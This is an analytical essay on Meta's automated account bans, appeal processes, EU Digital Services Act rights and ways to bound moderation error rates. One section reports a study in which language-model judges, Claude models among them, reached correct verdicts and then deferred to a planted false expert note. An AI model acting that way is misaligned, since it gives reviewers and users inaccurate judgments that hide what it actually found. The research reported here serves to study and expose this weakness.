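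Meta bans billions of accounts a year, according to *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* by McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board. McConnell accepts that many of these bans are legitimate but calls many others "inexplicable" and "unexplained".

### Banned for child sexual exploitation

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster in the summer of 2025 about bans they said were mistaken. Many had lost their accounts under Meta's rules on child sexual exploitation.

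In May, Instagram banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and agreed that he had broken the policy. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him too. He got his Facebook account back two days later but remained locked out of Instagram.

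Ryan's case is a reason not to assume that human review will correct the software's mistakes. The BBC didn't report what the reviewer saw, but a person who looks at the same evidence and knows the software's result may simply agree with it.

Other users knew of no human review of their cases. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces the BBC's account of a man from Aberdeen whom Instagram suspended on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram account and the connected Facebook and Messenger accounts.

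Meta didn't tell any of the users in the BBC's later report which post had broken the rules, so it was hard for them to defend themselves. A 21-year-old woman in Texas could only guess that it was a photograph of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. If B sent a German platform a complaint as vague as Meta's notice, the platform would probably have no duty to act on it.

In July 2025, Meta widened its policy so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). Ryan and the man from Aberdeen had already lost their accounts by then, so this change doesn't explain the earliest of these bans.

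Nobody can calculate an error rate from these complaints, because people who had shared abuse images would also deny it, and those who contact a broadcaster aren't a random sample. Meta often lifted bans after the BBC raised them, which suggests a good number were wrong. But it denied having a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram, and admitted only that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups.

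Meta also has strong reasons to act quickly. According to its integrity reports, its platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. If a suspicion about an account is correct, a delay could expose more children to harm. That harm is serious enough that a platform could justify suspending the account on fairly weak evidence.

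A permanent ban requires more certainty than a temporary suspension, and it is easy to get wrong when the offence is very rare. Even a tool that almost never flags innocent people can be wrong about half of those it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 in every million accounts share abuse images, and that a tool catches all of them but also flags one innocent account in 10,000. It would flag 100 guilty users and about 100 innocent ones, so a flagged user would have about a one-half probability of being guilty. That is enough for a temporary suspension while somebody investigates, but far below the 0.9 threshold for a ban.

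### From a flag to a final refusal

The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (July 2026) reported on several more bans. The clearest case was that of Camille Hanson, who lives in Portugal and teaches English online with her husband. They had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Hanson woke one night in March to a notification that Meta had flagged the accounts for deletion. In the notice, Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception but, according to Notebookcheck, did not identify the post that had allegedly broken them.

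Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her it would permanently delete all her information. "You cannot request another review of this decision," it added. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Meta had asked her anything about the business, such as what she sold or whether a customer had complained.

Meta had described its refusal as final, but it investigated after the Times raised the case. It concluded that the ban was a mistake, restored her account and apologised, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Times article. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

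The Times raised five accounts with Meta in all. Meta said it had wrongly banned two and rightly banned one, and that hackers had taken over the other two. One of the hacked accounts belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY. In 2025, Meta shut down six accounts that she used for work and personal life, citing child exploitation.

Meta maintains that it was right to ban the hacked accounts because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. The decision to ban the accounts may have been correct, but it also falsely accused Rodney of breaking those rules. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, so it had evidence that somebody else might be responsible.

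Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to consumer agencies and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. Meanwhile, sponsors who saw her new page with 500 followers doubted that the group had existed for 17 years.

Newer tools might handle such a case better. Meta described a test in which its AI identified an account takeover from the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A platform could use the same signs to avoid blaming an owner for a hacker's posts. It would also need to mention those signs in its notice, where it could tell the owner that the account had broken a rule without claiming to know who was using it.

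### What 13 percent fewer mistakes means

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the company's newer tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 percent more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts, which is a reason not to blame the newer tools for what happened to the Hansons. But the 13 percent figure compares the newer tools with human staff, so it doesn't show how much they improve on the older tools that made these mistakes.

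The figures come from internal tests, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it consistently does better than current methods (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of mistakes or a separate result for account bans. Some employees complained that Meta lacks adequate measures of how the models perform, but Meta rejects this criticism.

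Meta's precision figures give a rough idea of how often its enforcement is wrong. Precision is the share of enforcement actions against content that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. This is much more informative than Meta's claim that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of everything people post.

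Suppose that human reviewers also get 90 of every 1,000 removals wrong, and that "mistakes" means wrongful removals. With 13 percent fewer mistakes, wrongful removals would fall from 90 to 78. With 10 percent more violations found, correct removals would rise from 910 to 1,001. About 7 percent of removals would then be wrong, down from 9 percent. On Meta's scale, that would spare many people, but many more cases like the Hansons' could still occur.

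The averages also give equal weight to a wrongly removed holiday photo and a wrongly removed post that led Meta to call its author a child abuser. The error rate for accusations of fraud or child exploitation could be much lower or much higher than 9 percent.

Precision measures whether the content Meta acted on broke the rules, not whether the accused did anything wrong. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of that content as violating or not. A post by Rodney's hackers would count as correctly removed because it broke the rules, even though Meta punished the wrong person for it. In a dispute between A and B, a high precision score could likewise mean only that the moderator applies the rule against personal attacks well.

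An average over several months can also hide a short rise in errors. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

The newer models may also have learned some of the old mistakes. heise reports that Meta trained them partly on human reviewers' earlier appeal decisions. If those include decisions like the one that confirmed Ryan's ban, a model could learn to confirm similar bans. Careful checks of the training data would reduce that risk, but Meta doesn't mention any in its public descriptions.

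### The errors of autumn 2026

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account disappeared for about 90 minutes and that its administrators stayed locked out for several hours. Meta at first blamed an unusual burst of activity. A day later, it said its network security systems had detected someone using a Claude tool to read profiles and posts.

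In Brazil, President Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. The campaign alleged, among other errors, that Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into ones calling him a "future president". A moderator that relied on such a translation would miss the accusation or mistake it for praise.

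Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. So the company can provide quick human review under court scrutiny.

Ordinary users had less success. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts in May because Meta had removed the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not submitted any.

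An artists' platform run from Hamburg paid for Meta's subscription service in the hope of reaching a person. Its founder spoke to one once, but this did not help. EU law entitles users to a clear and specific reason for a ban, and Meta told Ströbele Romero that it provides one. Meta did not answer when she asked whether a human is guaranteed to review an appeal, but in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* it says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

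### Which of these mistakes came from language models?

Many people blame these bans on "AI", a term that covers keyword filters, trained classifiers, security software and language models. The table lists what is known about each case.

| Case | What Meta alleged or did | What kind of tool acted |
|---|---|---|
| The users in the BBC's reports, 2025 | Mostly child sexual exploitation | Unknown |
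| JuneteenthNY, 2025 | Child exploitation | An "older" AI tool, type not stated |
| The Hansons, March 2026 | Fraud and deception | An "older" AI tool, type not stated |
| Soza Martínez, May 2026 | No specific reason | Unknown |
| No Kings, October 2026 | Unusual activity | A network security system, according to Meta |
| Lula's campaign, October 2026 | Restricted sharing, mistranslated comments | Unknown |

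The older tools were probably classifiers. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* contrasts Meta's new language models with traditional classifiers, which struggle with satire and changing language. But Meta hasn't confirmed which type of tool banned the Hansons. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), identifies the likely cause of the 2025 bans only as AI or other automated systems.

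Wallace reports that language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta first used Google's Gemini for this, according to heise, and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Decoder reports that, according to one insider, the models still remove or hide harmless posts.

The bans in the table therefore can't show that language models are bad at judging accusations, but they are better evidence about procedure. A notice that names a crime without identifying the post would be unfair whether a classifier or a language model had flagged the account. A better model might make fewer false accusations, but the people it did accuse still wouldn't know which post they had to defend.

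### The Oversight Board's first case about a ban

Until 2026, the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about individual posts but not its account bans. The Board published its first decision on a ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026. Meta had referred the case, which involved an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers.

The account had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third post used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The Board upheld the permanent ban because it considered the two images credible threats to kill. It also agreed with Meta's decision to remove all three posts and two others that targeted different people.

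The journalist struggled to get Meta to act. She complained to employees she knew, who passed the case to internal experts. Meta removed only the post with the slur on the first review, then identified the threats and banned the account on the second. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

The Board thought the delay also harmed the man who made the threats, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change. Meta had restricted his account ten times in the previous year, but each time it stopped him only from broadcasting live, and he could still post. On Instagram, Meta had no temporary suspension between that mild restriction and a permanent ban.

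Meta's published rules were also inconsistent about when users might face a 30-day restriction on posting. One page gave the threshold as five strikes, the marks Meta records for violations, and another gave it as ten.

The evidence in this case was unusually clear because the threats were visible in the posts. The journalist also told the Board that the man had a history of violence and was stalking her offline. The Board cited her submissions as support for the credibility of the threats, but withheld some details for her safety. It received no statement from the man. The images alone were enough to justify the ban. But if the case had depended on the stalking, the Board would have had to judge a serious accusation after hearing only one side.

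The case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from people complaining about their own bans. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board can't verify these claims and called the evidence anecdotal, but it took the claims seriously enough to set out principles for the whole industry.

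The Oversight Board wants platforms to tell banned users which rule they broke and what part automation played, and to keep the reasons available to them after they lose access. It also objected to appeals that repeat the original automated process. Because the case was a pilot, these principles aren't formal recommendations, so Meta has no duty to respond to them.

### When the target of abuse gets punished

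The journalist's reports went unanswered for too long, but Meta didn't punish her for making them. Some people do get punished for reporting or replying to abuse, like the Reddit moderator who lost an account after reporting misuse of the report button. For people who reply to abuse, the main risk is that an automated filter will rate the reply as more offensive than the attack.

The best test of such a filter is an audit of AutoMod, the machine-learning tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private streams and had bots send more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless messages. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22 percent of the hateful messages and about 16 percent of the harmless ones.

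AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. The researchers took 110 slur-free hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all of them.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod, Twitch's filter, blocks inoffensive messages. Twitch allows sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way, so the researchers had GPT-4o write inoffensive messages, including educational and empowering ones, around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of them at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. Because every message was built around a sensitive phrase, the filter would block a much smaller share of ordinary messages.

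Together, the two results mean that a filter could pass harassment and block the victim's reply. Someone might write that people like B should go back where they came from, without using any word on the filter's list, and B might answer by repeating a slur that the same person used last week.

AutoMod also evaluated each message by itself. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. The messages didn't form a real conversation, but a filter that ignores context can't distinguish a reply from an unprovoked insult.

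Other tools make similar mistakes. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Hartmann and colleagues of several companies' moderation services, including OpenAI's. Most of the services missed implied hate and flagged too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful posts). Neither study counts how many people platforms have punished for answering a harasser, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

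Blocking a chat message is also much milder than banning an account. Mistakes are more dangerous on platforms where penalties accumulate. On Meta's platforms, a removed post can bring a strike, and enough strikes lead to a ban. Strikes expire after a year, but someone who faces constant abuse and often answers back could collect several in that time, while a harasser who avoids the words the filter looks for might collect none.

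Language models could do better. When Shukla and colleagues gave language models Twitch's guidelines, the models outperformed AutoMod at recognising hate speech. Language models can also read a whole thread if the platform supplies it.

Platforms can't exempt every reply, because almost everyone in a quarrel believes they are answering an attack. When B responds to A's accusation by calling A a stalker, B may be defending themselves against a lie or trying to frighten a truthful accuser into silence. A moderator that reads the whole thread can at least see that A's accusation came first and avoid punishing B as if the insult were unprovoked.

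## How appeals can correct the moderator, and what they show about its errors

An appeal is a request for a platform to review one of its decisions, and a reversal occurs when the platform then withdraws that decision. Appeals can correct individual mistakes. Their records also provide some of the few public clues to how often moderation goes wrong, although people often read too much into them.

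Suppose the moderator reads A's post and the four reports, and the platform then suspends B for a month.

### What B needs in order to appeal

If the notice reads only "You broke our rules on fraud", B can do little except deny it. The explanation a platform gives a user for an enforcement action is called a statement of reasons. A useful one would identify the post, name the rule and set out the facts the moderator relied on. If the moderator assumed that the family never received the money, B needs to know that, because a record of a bank transfer to the family would refute it. Otherwise, B may spend the whole appeal arguing that A is jealous and never address the payment.

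B also has to be able to add evidence. Some appeal forms offer little more than an "I disagree" button, so the reviewer has only the same thread to reread. That may be enough if the moderator misread a joke, but it won't help B, because the thread never showed where the money went.

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to change it. Both sides should have deadlines that give B time to get a bank statement and keep the platform from delaying the appeal until the month is over. If the platform misses its deadline, it could lift the suspension but keep A and B from contacting each other, so that the delay doesn't put either of them at risk.

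After the platform lifts the suspension, B may still have a strike that counts towards a future ban, and the people who reported B may still believe the platform found B guilty. To correct this fully, the platform should delete the strike, restore B's posts, and tell everyone who heard about the suspension that it was withdrawn. It shouldn't automatically punish A, who may have made an honest mistake.

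### Hearing both users safely

Most moderation appeals involve only a user and the platform, but when B appeals, the result also affects A. If the reviewer hears only from B, narrator bias could produce a reversal that the evidence doesn't support. And A may know something that changes the meaning of B's evidence, for example that the bank transfer was for 1,500 dollars, not 4,000.

A also needs a right of appeal. If the moderator had dismissed the reports, the platform might have wrongly turned away a truthful accuser. A platform that lets only punished users appeal can't use appeals to correct its wrongful refusals to act.

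The simplest appeal process is probably a single case that either user can open. The platform would tell the other user about the appeal, list the points that need an answer, and give both users the same time to reply. The reviewer would read both replies and send each user a decision with reasons.

The platform then has to protect people from retaliation. Suppose B has reported that A waited outside B's new flat on 12 May. Forwarding that sentence to A would confirm B's new address. The platform could instead ask A whether A has gone to B's home or workplace since April. The reviewer would see the full report, and A would see enough to answer it.

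Some accusations reveal their source however carefully the platform words them. If the sick neighbour's sister is the only person who could know that the money never arrived, B will guess that she said so. The platform can ask her permission to pass on the claim. If she refuses, it can look for other evidence or impose only a mild, temporary restriction, but it shouldn't ban B permanently on evidence that B has had no chance to answer. A language model could draft the edited version, but a person should check it, because Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 often left gendered pronouns in text it was supposed to redact.

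### What the Digital Services Act guarantees

Users in the European Union have a legal right to much of this under four main articles of the Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the EU published in 2022.

Article 17 requires a platform to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks its rules. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, whether it acted on a notice, the legal ground or rule, the part automated tools played, and the ways to challenge the decision. The platform may name the person who complained only where "strictly necessary", which protects A's friends and would also protect a frightened witness.

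Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who submitted a notice asking for a post's removal can also complain if the platform refuses. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must give reasons for the outcome either way. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

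The table shows how Articles 17 and 20 would apply to notices from A and B.

| The platform's decision | Who can complain |
|---|---|
| It removes A's post after B's notice | A |
| It leaves A's post up after B's notice | B |
| It suspends B after A's notice | B |
| It takes no action on A's notice | A |

The article's rule about automation doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case. A reviewer who spends an hour on the evidence clearly satisfies it, but a platform might argue that a person who approves hundreds of a model's drafts each day does too. In January 2026, a question published in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the European Commission how it reviews and enforces the ban on purely automated decisions.

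Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whether or not they have first complained to the platform. Nine such bodies exist in eight countries, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. They differ in the platforms, subjects and languages they cover. ADROIT, a Maltese body on the European Commission's list, might suit a dispute about B's collection because its areas of expertise include crowdfunding.

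Users pay little or nothing to take a dispute to the outside body, and a platform that loses pays the fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. Users can still go to court.

Under Article 23, after a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones, and must do the same for complaints. It has to consider how many unfounded submissions the person made, what share of their total these were, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. The rule would apply to a neighbour who reports B every week without evidence. It would probably not apply to A's four friends, because each of them filed only one report. It also would not apply to a single false accusation that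 seemed plausible at the time.

These rights have gaps. Articles 20 to 23 generally don't apply to small companies, so an independent neighbourhood website might owe B a statement of reasons but no appeal. All four articles place duties on the company that runs a platform, and it is less clear what they require when a group's volunteer administrator removes a post. Article 20 also doesn't require a platform to ask A for a reply when B complains, so a platform could comply and still hear only one side.

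### How often users win

Users win a large share of appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed about 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Kieran Maynard counted 45.3 million complaints that the largest platforms decided in the second half of 2025, of which 17.7 million (39 percent) led to full or partial reversals. Platforms reported these numbers themselves, and Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

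Outside bodies side with users even more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms in the year to March 2026. The centre ruled against the platform in 59 percent of the roughly 2,900 cases in which it could review the content.

The table gives the results that are most relevant to accusations between users.

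| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Any removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Any reported post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | Under 150 | 35% |
| A post removed as harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| A post reported as harassment or bullying and left up | 79 | 37% |
| A post removed as fraud or a scam | 33 | 58% |
| A post reported as fraud or a scam and left up | 45 | 80% |

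Platforms did better on harassment than on most other subjects, whether they had removed the post or left it up. That is mildly encouraging for a dispute like the one between A and B, but the samples are small and the category covers much more than accusations of crime. The fraud cases are mainly about scams such as fake investments, so they reveal little about neighbours who accuse each other of theft. The centre decides only whether a platform followed its own rules, so it couldn't tell B who was right about the money.

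These percentages depend heavily on which cases reach a reviewer, so none of them is an error rate for moderation in general. More than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor the media. These organisations know the rules and can choose what to submit, and they won 68 percent of the time. Excluding about 1,000 of these cases would lower the centre's overall rate from 59 to roughly 54 percent.

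Missing evidence has a bigger effect. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. Counting those as wins would raise the users' success rate to 88 percent, although nobody had looked at what most of those users had posted.

The same problem affects the even higher figure from User Rights, a German body that found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases. In cases where it could carry out a full legal review, the figure was 72.1 percent. Eder and colleagues present these numbers as evidence that outside review is valuable. They may be right, but two of the authors work for User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

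Account suspensions, which can do users the most harm, are also the hardest to review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The centre can't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a user wrongly banned for sharing such material has to appeal somewhere else. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act. If so, the Act would not cover many quarrels between users.

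Even a user who wins an appeal may get nothing. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok handled content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, while Meta did so in about 13 percent. Fewer than 7 percent of people who complained about Meta's platforms got the result they wanted. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide, so B's one-month suspension would have ended before a ruling. B might still want the ruling in order to get the strike removed.

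Some disputes end sooner because the platform reverses its decision after reading the user's explanation. This happened in 36 percent of User Rights' completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another. This suggests that many users had an explanation the platform could have accepted earlier if it had asked for one.

### When another model reviews the decision

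A platform with millions of appeals will be tempted to give the first review to a second language model. The second model usually has to be told what it is reviewing, and that information can bias the result.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing software. The judges could check by running code or opening the database. The researchers ran each model three times on every case and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a false note added to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the case and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

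The note overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that a model had originally got right, depending on the model and the type of task. It affected all four models on all five sets of tasks. In between two thirds and three quarters of these errors by the two Claude models, the model investigated and stated the correct conclusion in its own words, but then deferred to the note.

Even a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the case, overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In a related test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes from a supposed expert had the most effect and notes from an earlier AI judge had the least, though their effect was still substantial. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note that the agent had failed did more damage than a false note that it had succeeded.

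If the same thing happens in moderation, a reviewing model that reads "our first check found that B committed fraud" could examine B's receipt, recognise that it answers the accusation, and still uphold the suspension. The 40 percent figure can't be carried over to moderation, because checking whether an agent has moved 200 rows of a database is very different from judging a quarrel. But a model could well defer more to the first finding in A and B's dispute, where the evidence is less solid and there may be no answer it can verify, as there was in the database task.

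Simple countermeasures reduced the damage without eliminating it, and they also made the models ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake. A platform can avoid part of this trade-off by withholding the original verdict until the reviewing model has reached its own, much as in the blinded second runs described earlier. The reviewer would see the rule, the posts and both users' replies, but not who had appealed.

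Hiding the verdict doesn't make the second model independent, though. Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes because they made many of the same mistakes. Similar training may be one reason. Kath and colleagues describe research by Zhang (2025) in which two models trained on human feedback, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, tended to label too many posts abusive, while two models trained differently labelled too few. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. These models are old, but the result suggests that a platform can't count on a new prompt to correct a bias that comes from training. If the first moderator finds abuse too readily, a similar model may make the same mistake even if it never sees the original decision.

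### When a person sees the model's verdict first

Human reviewers can also defer to a model, as the person who confirmed Ryan's Instagram ban may have done. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on an algorithm's suggestions and began to make much the same judgments as it did.

Their own experiment has a more hopeful result. They showed 50 people real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site, and asked which side they supported. Some participants judged alone, while the others also saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, using the judgments of human moderators.

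People who judged alone showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party, usually the business. Those who saw the suggestions were less biased in most respects, although one bias grew stronger and a new one appeared. A business may know the platform's rules and be able to present its case in detail. In the neighbourhood group, A could have a similar advantage if A is an administrator who can cite the rules and B is a new member.

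The experiment shows that good advice with an AI label can make people fairer, but not what happens when the advice is wrong, which is what appeals are meant to correct. The best evidence on that comes from the reporting experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, in which wrong advice misled fewer people when it gave arguments on both sides instead of a single suggestion. Those people were filling in reports, but the lesson is probably similar for people deciding appeals.

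A platform could therefore have its reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the model's. If the two decisions differ, the reviewer would read the model's reasons along with the best argument against them. This takes longer, and a reviewer with a daily quota may rush the provisional decision. The platform could check for this by occasionally inserting cases with a deliberately wrong model verdict and counting how many the reviewer catches.

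The reviewer also needs the original posts and attachments, at least in cases that could end in a suspension or ban, because a model's summary might leave out B's receipt.

### Do people find a human appeal fairer?

People who lose an account often ask for a human reviewer, as the petition against Meta's bans shows, but there is less evidence that human review makes the process seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which being able to contest an algorithm's decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

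I wouldn't conclude from this that users don't care who hears their appeal. A study can miss an effect that exists, and this one was about algorithmic decisions in general. People might also react differently to a human who reads their evidence and replies to it than to one who only supervises a system. We still lack an experiment in which similar users lose the same dispute, and some hear from a person while others hear from a model that gives equally good reasons. It would need to ask both A and B whether the process was fair, since the winner and loser may disagree.

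The experience of Appeals Centre Europe suggests that winning an appeal isn't enough either. Every week the centre hears from frustrated users whose appeals it has decided in their favour by default, without anyone examining their case. Many of them presumably still don't have their account back.

How fair an appeal seems is also a poor guide to its accuracy. A friendly model that thanks B for the receipt, discusses it at length and upholds the suspension might get better ratings than a tired employee who restores the account without comment. A platform should measure both and shouldn't use satisfaction scores as evidence that its decisions are right.

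### What 1,000 reversals can prove

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 1,000 after deciding that the posts never broke its rules. The 25 percent reversal rate equals the moderator's overall error rate only if the appealed removals are typical of all removals, and there is no reason to assume they are. Users who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which would make 25 percent too high an estimate. Innocent users may also give up or never learn that they can appeal, which would have the opposite effect.

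*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) shows that reversals set a lower bound on the error rate. The platform has admitted that the 1,000 removals it reversed were wrong, so at least 1 percent of the 100,000 removals were errors, though the true rate may be far higher.

The table shows how much depends on the 96,000 removals that nobody appealed. It assumes that the platform decided all 4,000 appeals correctly.

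| Removals nobody appealed | Total wrong removals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 1,000 | 1% |
| One in twelve was wrong | 9,000 | 9% |
| One in four was wrong | 25,000 | 25% |

All three rows fit the appeal records equally well. The middle row happens to match the error rate that Meta's precision figure implies for Facebook.

The bound holds no matter who appeals. If only angry people or only experts appealed, the count might be much smaller than the true number of errors, but it would still be a minimum. A platform can also check the bound at any time, because later appeals can only add to the count.

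Agarwal and colleagues say the platform should count a reversal only if it concerns one of the 100,000 removals, and should count it only once. If the platform compares January's removals with all the reversals it made in January, some of those reversals will concern posts it removed in December. The reviewer must also have used the same evidence, version of the rules and standard as the moderator. So if the platform restored 1,400 posts, it might have to leave out 250 because the user supplied new evidence, 100 because it restored them as a goodwill gesture, and 50 because they were duplicates or came from another month, leaving the 1,000 that count.

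If the platform removes B's fundraising post as fraud and restores it after B sends a receipt, the condition about evidence means the reversal doesn't count. The moderator may have judged the thread as well as anyone could without the receipt. From B's point of view, the platform still treated an innocent person as a thief. The bound measures only mistakes in applying the platform's rules, so it leaves out many of the mistakes that matter most when users accuse each other of crimes.

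Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reversals may be wrong. If e is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, the rule becomes:

error rate ≥ (1 − e) × reversals / removals

If e is 10 percent, the minimum in the example falls from 1 to 0.9 percent. Suppose the platform had promised beforehand to keep its error rate for these removals to 0.8 percent. It has broken that promise unless at least 20 percent of its reversals were not genuine. The platform can publish that figure so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

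This test can show that the platform broke its promise, but not that it kept it. If the platform had reversed 500 removals, other errors might still be among the removals nobody appealed. It could also reduce the number of reversals by rejecting more appeals, without improving its decisions. And if it had allowed appeals against only 700 of the 100,000 removals, reversals couldn't have shown an error rate above 0.8 percent, even if every appeal had succeeded.

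Comparing reversals with the platform's own quality checks can expose measurement errors, but it reveals little about how well the moderator performs. Suppose experts recheck a random sample and estimate that at most 3,000 removals were wrong, while the platform has reversed 4,000. There must be an error in the sample or in the records. But if the moderator gets worse and the sample correctly reflects this, the estimated maximum rises along with the reversals, so the comparison doesn't reveal the decline.

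European law doesn't yet make the useful version of the test possible. It requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools, but it doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed. In the example, that would be 99 percent, and the 1,000 reversals could never show the figure to be wrong because it is calculated from them.

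Agarwal and colleagues work for Meta, and their paper contains no data from any platform. But their argument is simple enough to check without trusting them, and outsiders can use it to hold companies like Meta to a published target. It is not yet clear whether platforms can match appeals to the right removals in practice.

### The posts that stayed up

We can't tell from the 1,000 reversals how many posts the moderator wrongly left up, because those posts had no removal to reverse. If A falsely accuses B and the moderator leaves the accusation online, the count doesn't include the harm to B. It also leaves out cases where B threatens A and the moderator finds nothing wrong. A platform that removed very little could have an excellent record on appeals and still fail most of the people who asked it for help.

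Agarwal and colleagues propose a separate bound for these errors, based on the number of posts that the platform first left up but later removed after a report, under the same rules and on the same evidence. Suppose there are 11,000 such posts. At most 99,000 of the 100,000 removals were correct, since the platform has admitted that 1,000 were wrong. The moderator therefore caught at most 90 percent of the posts that broke the rules (99,000 out of 110,000).

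This calculation is less reliable because it is valid only if the 100,000 include every removal of rule-breaking posts in the area under study, by any tool or person. If another team removed 20,000 more, the real share could be above 90 percent. The calculation again excludes reports that succeed only because of new evidence, so it would miss a false accusation that B finally disproves with a receipt.

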